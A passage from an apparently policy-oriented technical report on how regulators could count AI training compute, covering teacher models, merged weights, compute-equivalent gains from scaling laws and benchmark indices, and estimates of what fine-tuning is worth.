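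The annex is stricter if the student starts from the teacher's weights, because developers must count the compute used to train any existing weights they build into a new model. The total for a student that begins as a cut-down copy of the 400-billion-parameter teacher therefore includes the teacher's full 3.6e25 FLOP, which exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. The total for a student of the same size that starts from random weights and learns from the teacher's text is 8.5e23 FLOP.

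A regulator could also count everything a developer did to produce a model, including its teachers and experiments. The main argument for this is that exclusions create loopholes. If discarded branches don't count, a developer can do useful work in one, keep the results and delete the weights. But such a broad rule would probably need exemptions for open resources and safety training. Otherwise a small company that used a free model would have to count all of that model's compute, and a developer just below a threshold could stay there by doing less safety training. With both exemptions, the student's total is 3.7e25 FLOP plus experiments if the developer trained the teacher, and 8.5e23 FLOP plus experiments if the teacher is someone else's open model.

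The broadest possible rule counts every computation in a model's causal history, whoever carried it out. It includes the models that generated the training data, the models that generated those models' training data, and so on. Licences make no difference, so an openly licensed teacher still brings the student's total to 3.7e25 FLOP.

This sum needs a stopping point. Web text now includes a lot of writing by language models, so a new model trained on it descends from many earlier ones. A cut-off date would help, because data that provably existed before language models came into wide use would add no compute to the total. But developers have no practical way to find out which model wrote which page of newer web text.

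### The rules compared

The first table shows where the rules differ. "Whole development" has the two exemptions just described, and "not addressed" means the source gives no rule for the case.

| | Heim and Koessler | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission, cumulative count | Whole development | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training | Not addressed | Not addressed | No, if the teacher is frozen | No | Yes, unless open | Yes |
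| Teacher's probabilities | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes | Yes, under the general rule | Yes | Yes |
| Public synthetic data | Not addressed | Not addressed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | Not addressed | Not addressed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discarded samples | Not addressed | Not addressed | No | Yes, if the data are private | Yes | Yes |
| Failed experiments | No | No | No | No | Yes | Only if their outputs were reused |
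| Merged weights | Not addressed | Sum, if trained further together | Unique part, or maximum | Sum | Each run once, unless open | Each run once |
| Open resources | Not addressed | Not addressed | No special rule | Only public synthetic data exempt | Exempt | Counted |
| Safety training | No | No exemption | Yes | Yes, but not testing | Exempt | Yes |

The second table gives the student's total in FLOP under each rule. For sources that do not address teachers, the totals assume that a developer reports only what the text requires.

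| Rule | Developer's own teacher | Ten samples for each one kept | Someone else's open teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | 4.8e22 | 4.8e22 | 4.8e22 |
| Frontier Model Forum | 4.8e22 | 4.8e22 | 4.8e22 |
| Erben and colleagues | 4.8e22 | 4.8e22 | 4.8e22 |
| European Commission, general-purpose test | 4.8e22 | 4.8e22 | 4.8e22 |
| European Commission, systemic-risk test, private data | 8.5e23 | 8.0e24 | 8.5e23 |
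| European Commission, systemic-risk test, public data | 4.8e22 | 4.8e22 | 4.8e22 |
| Whole development, before experiments | 3.7e25 | 4.4e25 | 8.5e23 |
| Whole history | 3.7e25 | 4.4e25 | 3.7e25 |

### Merged and reused weights

Merging raises the same problem in a different form, because merged models often share an ancestor. Suppose two teams each fine-tune the base model on 3 trillion tokens, using 1.44e23 FLOP per team, and someone averages the resulting weights. Each fine-tuned version has a total of 8.64e23 FLOP. Adding the two totals gives 1.73e24 FLOP, which counts the base model's training twice.

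Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the compute each team used separately, which gives 7.2e23 + 2 × 1.44e23 ≈ 1.01e24 FLOP. They apply the same principle to snapshots from a single training run, so the total is the compute of that run. They say that counting every model in full would overstate what the merged model can do, because merging brings diminishing returns. The European Commission wants the total to include the training compute of all the combined weights. It does not discuss shared ancestors, but counting the base model once seems the natural reading, because its training happened only once.

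Erben and colleagues use a different rule for models that start from existing weights, counting only the compute of the largest contributor. Their example is a mixture of experts, a network that activates only some of its parts for each token, assembled from ten models that each took 1e25 FLOP to train. Under this rule the total is 1e25 FLOP, rather than the sum of 1e26. They argue that such a model mostly uses abilities its parts already had, much like a system that sends each question to whichever of several separate models is best at it.

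The comparison is weak because developers usually train the assembled network further, so that the parts learn to work together. The Frontier Model Forum counts all the computation in that case. Counting only the maximum also creates a loophole. A developer could combine ten models of 9e24 FLOP each and stay below the EU threshold, although the parts took 9e25 FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but had seen no evidence of anyone exploiting it. They are also inconsistent, since they add up the compute when a developer joins separately trained text and image models.

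Adding up the compute of all the training runs, counting each run once, is a better way to record inherited compute than taking the maximum. The maximum is a guess at what the combined model can do, and testing the model would measure that better.

### Failed experiments and safety training

The three documents that discuss failed experiments all exclude them. The European Commission does so because they improve the final model only through what people learn from them. The amount of compute excluded is large. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a quarter of research and development spending on compute at each of the three companies they studied. Final runs probably account for a higher share of the operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

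One objection to counting experiments is that two practically identical models could have very different totals if one company spent a year finding a good training method and a rival read about it and copied it. The loophole argument has some merit here, but the European Commission has partly dealt with it by exempting experiments in generating data only if they fail and the developer discards the results.

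Safety training can add very little to the total. Preference tuning added almost nothing to the compute of Tülu 3 405B, so exempting training of that size would affect only models right at a threshold. Erben and colleagues oppose an exemption because the same training often makes a model both safer and more useful, and nobody can tell which operations had which effect. The European Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, because these don't improve the model's capabilities. It does not exempt safety training that changes the weights.

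### Should the student's total include its teacher's training?

Leaving the teacher's compute out of the total hides much of what the student depends on. Producing the student's training text required a teacher trained with 3.6e25 FLOP, whether by the student's developer or by someone else. Epoch AI warns that official counts may cover a shrinking share of the compute that makes models capable, citing Meta's use of Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, to train the smaller ones. A developer could also keep a large teacher in-house and release only its students, each with a low compute count.

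But including the teacher counts the same training run again for every student. If the developer trained 20 students, their totals would add up to more than 7e26 FLOP, although the teacher was trained only once. Each total would also contain very little information about the student. A text classifier with 100 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens from the same teacher, takes 6e17 FLOP to train. With the teacher included, its total would be 3.6e25 FLOP, practically the same as the 8-billion-parameter student's and well above the EU threshold.

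Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students does not solve this, because the developer could bring a model back below the EU threshold by training more students. A single student would be assigned the full 3.6e25 FLOP, but if the developer trained three more, each would be assigned 9e24 and the first student's total would drop to about 9.8e24.

The records are often missing too. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a preference-tuning dataset whose creators used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training compute. Companies may also have reasons to hide where their data came from. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. Even if MiniMax wanted to include Claude's training compute, it would have to guess the figure. Erben and colleagues also point out that, even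 with full records, nobody knows how to convert a teacher's contribution to a student's abilities into a share of the teacher's compute.

The case against a single total that includes the teacher is therefore stronger, at least for a legal threshold. A developer could still disclose the teacher by reporting the student's own training (4.8e22 FLOP), the teacher's forward passes (8e23) and the teacher's training (3.6e25) as separate figures. Regulators could then see that a small model had a very large teacher without treating the two as equally capable. How much a student gains from its teacher has to be measured. The developer can usually take the first figure from its own logs, and the second if it ran the teacher itself. If the teacher is a closed model from another company, the developer may only be able to name it instead of giving the third figure.

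## How can a change in performance be converted into training compute?

Testing a model before and after a modification gives two losses or two benchmark scores, not FLOP. Converting the difference into compute requires an estimate of how much extra training would have produced the same improvement without the modification. This estimate relies on a curve of performance against compute for a particular training method, and the choice of curve can affect it more than the test results do.

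### The compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) use a four-step procedure to compare improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools.

1. Train a model with compute C, using the best split between model size and data, and measure its performance p.
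2. Measure the performance p* of a model that has the same training compute and the modification.
3. Estimate C′, the compute with which the unmodified recipe would reach p*, again using the best split.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

The ratio excludes the compute used to make the modification, so two modifications with the same effect have the same gain even if one took more compute.

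Step 3 is the hard one because the larger unmodified model usually doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results. Where a small modified model beat a large unmodified one, they used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model generated 100 candidate answers to each school mathematics problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the best. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26.

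Other estimates used interpolation. A better way of training the verifier raised a mathematics score by 8 percentage points, while 200 times more pre-training compute raised it by 20. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times the compute. With three or more unmodified models of different sizes, a researcher can instead fit a curve and read C′ off it.

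If the models are otherwise alike, the lower bound is the most trustworthy of these estimates because it does not assume anything about the shape of the curve. But it cannot exceed the ratio of training compute between the models available for comparison. A 1,000-fold gain would still appear as "at least 26" if nobody had tested a larger model.

### Adjusted compute for reused models

In Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), Matthew Barnett applies a similar idea to developers who use an old model to help train a new one. His term for effective compute is adjusted compute, A, which he defines as the compute that a model trained from scratch would need to match the new model. He measures the benefit of reuse as the ratio A/C, where C is the actual compute of the new run.

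Barnett models a developer who trains a new model every year with the previous one as a teacher:

A(this year) = C(this year) + α × A(last year)

The re-use efficiency α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old model's adjusted compute that carries over. Suppose last year's model took 7.2e23 FLOP from scratch and this year's run uses 4.2 times as much, the yearly growth that Barnett took as current. With α = 0.9, adjusted compute is 3.02e24 + 0.65e24 = 3.67e24 FLOP, so the ratio of adjusted compute to the compute of this year's run, A/C, is about 1.2. If the developer repeats this every year and budgets grow by a factor r each time, the ratio settles at r / (r − α). With perfect re-use, it would reach only 4.2 / 3.2 ≈ 1.3 at the current growth rate, but could reach about 4 if budgets grew by a factor of 1.3 a year.

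These results follow from assumptions about α, which Barnett varies but does not measure. He is more pessimistic about continuing to train the old weights, because a developer who keeps an outdated architecture may not get the full benefit of newer methods, and after a few rounds training from scratch can be better.

A/C and the compute-equivalent gain have different denominators, and for small modifications the difference is enormous. If fine-tuning the base model on a billion tokens (4.8e19 FLOP) had no effect at all, the compute-equivalent gain would be 1. But A/C would be about 15,000, because the base model's 7.2e23 FLOP would be in the numerator and only the fine-tuning in the denominator. The ratio makes sense for large new training runs, which is what Barnett designed it for.

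### Working backwards from a loss

When the measure of performance is loss, a scaling law can supply the curve. Under the law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a developer with a fixed budget gets the lowest loss when

0.34 × size term = 0.28 × data term

At that point, shifting a little compute from size to data or back no longer helps. For the base model the left side is 0.059 and the right side 0.024, so the model is too small for the compute that went into it. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives the least compute that can reach a loss L. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as

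C ≈ 5.4e19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

The base model's predicted loss is 1.949, which is 0.2585 above the irreducible loss. The formula converts this to about 3.6e23 FLOP, enough to train a 26-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens. Training the base model took 7.2e23 FLOP, so its effective compute on this recipe is half its actual compute even before any modification.

If a modification lowers the loss by 0.02, the gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by (0.2585 / 0.2385)^6.5 ≈ 1.7 along the best split. Effective compute rises from 3.6e23 to 6.1e23 FLOP, which is still less than the developer used for the original training.

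The answer is different if the reference recipe keeps the model at 8 billion parameters and only trains it for longer. The size term then stays fixed, and the data term has to fall from 0.084 to 0.064. That takes (0.084 / 0.064)^(1/0.28) ≈ 2.6 times as much data, and so 2.6 times the compute, or 1.9e24 FLOP. The loss reduction is the same in both calculations, but the answers differ because this recipe can't use the extra compute to make the model larger.

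The refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a further set of answers:

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's effective compute, best split | 3.6e23 FLOP | 1.3e23 FLOP |
| Gain from a 0.02 lower loss, best split | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Gain from a 0.02 lower loss, size fixed | 2.6 | 15.5 |
| Largest loss reduction that more data could match, size fixed | 0.084 | 0.032 |

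The two gains at fixed size differ so much because the fits have different data terms. If a modification lowered the loss by 0.05, a finite amount of extra data could match it under the published constants, but no amount could under the refit. The gain along the best split hardly changes between the fits, so it seems the better choice for a model trained as long as this one. But the two fits' estimates of the base model's effective compute still differ by nearly a factor of three.

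The power of 6.5 in the formula also magnifies measurement errors. If the base model's true loss were 0.01 lower than measured, its effective compute would be about 29% higher. The loss must also be measured on the same kind of text, tokenised in the same way, as the losses used to fit the law. Gundlach and colleagues list fitted values of the irreducible loss from 1.68 to 2.01 across various datasets and studies. On a dataset with an irreducible loss of 2.01, no model could reach the base model's loss of 1.949.

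Leaving out the irreducible loss makes the compute estimate far too low. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, calculate that a 2% lower loss is equivalent to 14.4% more training compute, and base a proposed rule for fine-tuned models on this figure. Their calculation, 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, assumes that training could remove all of the loss. In the scaling law they cite, the exponent applies only to the loss above the irreducible 1.69. For the base model, a 2% reduction is 0.039, and matching it takes about 2.9 times the compute, with the best split between model size and training data. An extra 15% of compute would lower the loss by only about 0.3%.

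### Where the conversion breaks down

A poor reference recipe makes a modification look better than it is. Davidson and colleagues first used Google's PaLM models to estimate the gain from asking a model to reason step by step, and found a factor of more than 9 on many benchmarks. The largest PaLM model had too little training data for its size, so its extra compute had improved performance less than it could have. With another company's models, which were probably better trained, most estimates were between 1.2 and 2. Part of the drop came from using tests that involved less mathematics.

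The performance measure matters at least as much. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of over 3,900 when performance is measured by how often human raters preferred its answers, but find no gain on many standard language tests. OpenAI had trained the model on such preferences, so the first figure reflects success at the training objective more than general ability. The test conditions matter too, since choosing among 100 answers greatly increases the compute needed to run the model, and the gain does not account for this increase.

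The conversion also requires performance to keep rising with training compute. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, a model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion, so the fitted curve sloped downwards. As a result, the estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning was 0.05, equivalent to discarding 95% of the training compute, even though the technique raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate meaningless.

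When extra compute barely raises the unmodified models' scores, even a modest improvement converts into an enormous multiple of training compute. That multiple may reflect how little training helps on the test rather than how much the modification does. For Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific text, a straight-line fit gave a multiple of 1,700 on a hard mathematics benchmark, and 1.2 million when the model also took a majority vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues think the straight line probably doesn't describe the true relationship between compute and score.

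Sometimes C′ does not exist. If a modification lets a model browse the web, no amount of training compute will give the same ability to a model without tools. C′ also does not exist when the modified model scores above the highest level that the unmodified recipe can reach. Mislabelled questions make the conversion harder too, because they keep even a perfect model below 100% and leave the best models with similar scores near the top.

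### Does a gain hold at other scales?

If a modification lowers the loss by the same amount for every model, its gain is larger for models trained with more compute. Under the published constants and the best split, a reduction of 0.02 is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.2 for a model trained with 1e21 FLOP, and by 2.5 for one trained with 1e25. Large models are on a flatter part of the curve, where the same improvement takes proportionally more compute. For the gain to stay constant, the loss reduction would have to shrink as models grow.

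Gundlach and colleagues tested how scale affects the gains from changing the way language models are trained from scratch. They compared the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. At a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible level, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At 2.5 above that level, where both kinds of model had to be larger, the factor was 29. Extrapolating the fitted curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

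Some other improvements brought a roughly constant gain over the range of compute the researchers tested. When they took a modern Transformer and reversed four changes that developers had adopted since 2017, its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as the unmodified model's (an exponent of 0.089 instead of 0.093).

Gundlach and colleagues extend all their results to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from switching to Transformers and adopting the split between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The benefit of both changes depends on scale. At small scales, the total gain was under 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test.

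The exact total is unreliable. By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments took about 2e17 FLOP to train, so the curves are extrapolated to about 65,000 times more compute than the data covers. Changing the gap between the two architectures' exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curve is fixed to a loss within the tested range. The increase from 7.9 to 29 is better evidence because it lies within or close to that range.

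When a gain varies with scale, its size also depends on which model's compute stays fixed. Gundlach and colleagues' published coefficients imply that an LSTM would need roughly 500 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1e20 FLOP, while a Transformer would need about a 90th as much compute to match an LSTM trained with 1e20 FLOP. Both are reasonable ways to define the gain. Davidson and colleagues use the first and mention the second as equally valid.

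The choice of reference can determine whether there seems to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that activate only part of their network for each token. The models' gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

Gains from several changes do not simply multiply either. In the same study, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9. A developer who fine-tunes a model and then applies a second technique should therefore measure the final model rather than multiply two published gains.

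All this concerns training from scratch, and modifications to a finished model could behave differently. Davidson and colleagues found some signs that the benefit of a modification also depends on model size. Step-by-step reasoning helps large models more, and small models struggled to learn to use tools. In other cases the benefit might shrink with size. Without tests at several sizes, there is no good reason to apply a gain measured on the 8-billion-parameter base model to a model fifty times larger.

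### Scales built from many benchmarks

Loss is often unavailable for closed models, and it is a poor measure of a model's ability once its developer has tuned it to answer questions instead of continuing text. Benchmark scores are easier to get, but a single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability, so several research groups have combined many benchmarks into a common scale.

In their work on observational scaling laws, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reduce the scores of many public models to a few underlying abilities. They assume that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those abilities. Under that assumption, a researcher can express any model's performance as the training compute a reference family would need to match it.

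Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, make no assumption about compute when they build their scale. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The S-shaped curve handles floors and ceilings better than a straight line because it reflects that going from 90% to 95% takes a larger increase in capability than going from 50% to 55%.

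Epoch AI maintains a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses Bayesian statistics to give each model a best estimate and a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information about ability.

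To place a modified model on the index, a developer would test it on several such benchmarks and find the capability that best fits all the scores. For a single benchmark, the formula turns round to

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Epoch AI's documentation covers ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A model with a capability of 145 should score 48% on ARC-AGI and 49% on WeirdML. Suppose fine-tuning raises the ARC-AGI score to 72% and leaves the WeirdML score unchanged. The ARC-AGI score now implies a capability of 150, while the WeirdML score still implies 145. Fitting both scores would give a value between the two, which would not describe the model's ability on either benchmark well.

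The original model should take the same tests as the modified model and be included in the same fit. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's value can change even if its own scores have not. Comparing a new value for the modified model with an old one for the original could therefore show a difference that the modification did not cause.

### From index points to FLOP

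The index still needs a conversion to compute. Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of training compute for models that share a recipe. An increase of ΔC in capability is then worth a factor of

e^(ΔC / k)

where k is the slope of that line. They had enough data to estimate k for just three families, all from Meta and with four models each. The values were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, with an average of 0.168. They do not know why the last one is so much lower. They left distilled models out of the compute analysis, since the compute of the final training run may not account for all of such a model's ability.

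These values of k apply to the scale in the original paper, where GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have 1.81 and 1.97. The 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the current index therefore correspond to 0.68 to 0.84 on the older scale, and a 5-point improvement corresponds to 0.17 to 0.21. With the average k, a 5-point improvement is equivalent to about 3 times the training compute. With the highest and lowest k, the range is about 2.3 to 5.8 times. This conversion is rough because the two versions of the index use different data and fitting methods.

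The measurement adds its own error. In Epoch AI's published figures for leading models, the 90% intervals are about 3 to 5 points wide, for example 140.9 to 143.7 for OpenAI's o1 and 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini. If the errors for the original and modified models are independent, the difference between their scores is uncertain by roughly 2 to 3.5 points either way. In the worst case for both measurement and conversion, a measured improvement of 5 points could correspond to anything from 1.3 to 20 times the compute. An improvement equivalent to 1.7 times the compute, like the 0.02 reduction in loss, could easily go unnoticed.

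Assuming independence is cautious, since a model and its modified version will share some quirks and are given the same tests. More benchmarks would narrow the intervals further. The uncertainty in k is harder to reduce, because that requires more families of models that share a recipe and have known compute. Epoch AI has much less compute data for closed models, and its benchmark coverage of small models is less complete.

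A single number also can't show which kinds of task a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involved images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. They cite an analysis in which two dimensions explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. Modified models are likely to be more uneven across tasks than these, since many developers fine-tune for a single purpose. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index score despite being very capable in its field.

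Alongside its general index, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 points in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general index of 160. A developer could measure a mathematics fine-tune this way, but the resulting compute figure would apply only to mathematics. It would also be too high if the developer had trained the model specifically to do well on the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of models with public weights do this more aggressively, and those are the models that outsiders most often modify.

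## How much training compute is a fine-tune worth?

Published compute-equivalent gains for fine-tuning range from 1 (no improvement) to several thousand. The fine-tuning itself used between about 0.001% and 10% of the original training compute. Much of the spread in gains comes from the choice of test and comparison model.

### Early estimates for individual techniques

The 2023 estimates by Davidson and colleagues cover models that are now old. These are the main ones for fine-tuning:

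| Fine-tune | Comparison behind the estimate | Gain | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, which learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Beat GPT-3, a model with 26 times as many parameters | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% |
| WebGPT, which learned to browse the web from human demonstrations | Eight times more demonstrations helped more than going from 13 to 175 billion parameters | About 13 | 0.01% |
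| RETRO, which learned to use retrieved text | 172 million parameters beat 7.5 billion | 43 at predicting Wikipedia text; almost none on two other datasets | Under 3.3% |
| Training on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | Tuning the smallest model helped more than using one 22 times larger | Over 22 | 0.04% |
| Minerva, tuned on scientific papers | 8 billion parameters beat 540 billion | Over 67 on two hard tests; about 5 on two easier ones | 10% |
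| InstructGPT | 1.3 billion parameters beat 175 billion | Over 130 on three language tests; none on many others | 0.3% |

Most of these estimates are the training compute of a larger untuned model divided by that of a small tuned one. For Toolformer and GPT-3, the ratio is 3.1e23 / 1.5e22 ≈ 20. GPT-3 comes from a different model family, so some of that gain may be due to better training data or design. The coding estimate compares the tuned model with one that had no coding fine-tuning, and each model had 100 attempts per problem. Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller gain against a stronger baseline. They warn that researchers may choose tests that favour their own technique.

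### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

The most striking recent gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of the model that went from pre-training to reinforcement learning without supervised tuning. Its average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning.

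*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this stage at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training chip time. Its share of operations was probably much lower. The run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Assuming an average of 8,000 tokens per answer, generation, reference passes and updates would have taken about 1.6e22 FLOP for a model with 37 billion active parameters. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3e24 FLOP, so the share would be around 0.5%.

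Erben and colleagues cite an outside estimate that 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute went to post-training, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. R1 had more stages than R1-Zero, but reaching 20% would have taken nearly seven times R1-Zero's chip time.

The AIME scores alone don't give a compute-equivalent gain, because that requires a curve of score against training compute for similar models without reasoning training. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Epoch AI fitted such a curve to OpenAI's GPT models and estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was about 9 times as much. Across three mathematics and science tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with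 a central value of around 10. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

Part of the gain comes from longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of training from that of extra thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would be roughly threefold from each. This split is imprecise because, even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. The model pairs are also partly guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

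Khatri and colleagues measured something different: how the success rate of one model rises with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. In over 400,000 chip-hours of experiments, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, they found that the curve levels off:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the success rate before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value found for the paper's recommended method, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice Cmid and 94% at four times Cmid. Fits to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half well.

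The performance ceiling for reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. Llama 4 Scout, which activates 17 billion parameters per token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. No amount of further reinforcement learning with the same method would take the smaller model past its ceiling, so beyond that point the larger model's extra pre-training has no equivalent in reinforcement-learning compute.

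*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compares pre-training with reinforcement learning at equal total compute. The researchers pre-trained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They measured how often a model solved a puzzle in one attempt (pass@1) and in at least one of 16 attempts (pass@16). Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. On pass@16, the larger models' curves were nearly flat, and spending the same compute on more pre-training often worked better. A FLOP of reinforcement learning can therefore be worth more than a FLOP of pre-training when measured by pass@1, but less when measured by pass@16.

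The benefit also depends on the model's pre-training. Models with a lower pre-training loss did better after reinforcement learning, and those that had seen more tokens improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics and tested at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. A gain measured on one base model may therefore not hold even for an earlier snapshot of the same model.

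### Why the operations spent predict little

Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data. This took about 2% of the original training compute. Using 2% more compute for ordinary training does very little by comparison. The published scaling law for Chinchilla predicts that 2% more data would lower its loss by about 0.05%.

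The fine-tuning data covered mainly one kind of problem, whereas ordinary training spreads its effect across everything in the text. Similar techniques brought a model with only 125 million parameters to 63% on GSM8K, but Erben and colleagues add that such small models seem less flexible across fields than larger ones. A high score reached this way is weak evidence of how well a model would do on other tests.

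The quality of the data can matter more than the amount of training. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues report, a small model learned to code from a larger model's solutions, and its success rate with 100 attempts per problem rose from 7.5% to 21.5%. When the researchers first ran the solutions and trained the model only on the correct ones, the rate rose to 38.2% instead. Running short programs takes negligible compute compared with training.

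Extra operations can also improve a model very little. In *RLP* (2025), a model writes a short line of reasoning before predicting the next piece of text, and earns a reward if the reasoning improves the prediction. With four attempts at each prediction, this raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0% to 41.4%. With 32 attempts, which generate eight times as much text, the average was 41.8%.

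Details of the training method can have a large effect while adding almost no extra compute. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted performance ceiling of one method from 52% to 61% by calculating the model's last layer at higher precision. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in their final recipe, so the value of a known improvement depends on what else the developer does.

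Davidson and colleagues found that techniques with larger gains tended to use more compute, either in fine-tuning or in use, but there were large exceptions. WebGPT achieved a gain of 13 with a thousandth of the share of compute that Minerva used for a gain of 5 on easier tests.

### How much task data does pre-training replace?

Fine-tuning is cheap because the model has already learned much of what the task requires. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained some models on Python code from scratch and others on ordinary text first, then compared their losses on Python. The effective data transferred is the additional Python that a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to match the fine-tuned one. Where Python data was scarce, they found

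DT = 1.9e4 × DF^0.18 × N^0.38

where DT is the effective data transferred and DF the fine-tuning data, both in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For a model with 40 million parameters, the formula gives:

| Fine-tuning data (characters) | Effective data transferred (characters) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |

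The measured ratio for the first row was about 1,000, so the fit there is accurate only to within about a factor of two. Because the exponent on DF is 0.18, ten times more fine-tuning data raises the effective data transferred by only about half, and the ratio falls about 6.6-fold. A model benefits greatly from knowing English and general patterns in text when it has little Python to learn from, but with plenty of Python it can learn the same things from the Python itself.

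Pre-training can hurt performance when data is abundant. Hernandez and colleagues found that some small pre-trained models performed worse than models trained from scratch, apparently because pre-training had left their weights in a state that adapted poorly.

Effective data transferred measures what pre-training is worth to a fine-tune, which is the reverse of a compute-equivalent gain. It can still be converted into compute if the reference is a model of the same size trained from scratch on task data alone. If training compute is estimated as 6ND, the 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 3 million characters of Python has the effective compute of a run on 218 million characters. That figure applies only to Python and could be far below the compute the model's developer used for pre-training, since most of what a model learns from English text doesn't help it predict code.

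The constants are specific to this pair of datasets, so a developer would need to measure them again for another task. Mixing other programming languages into the pre-training data lowered the exponent on DF to about 0.1 and raised the constant in front roughly elevenfold.

### The proposal to count fine-tuning above 15%

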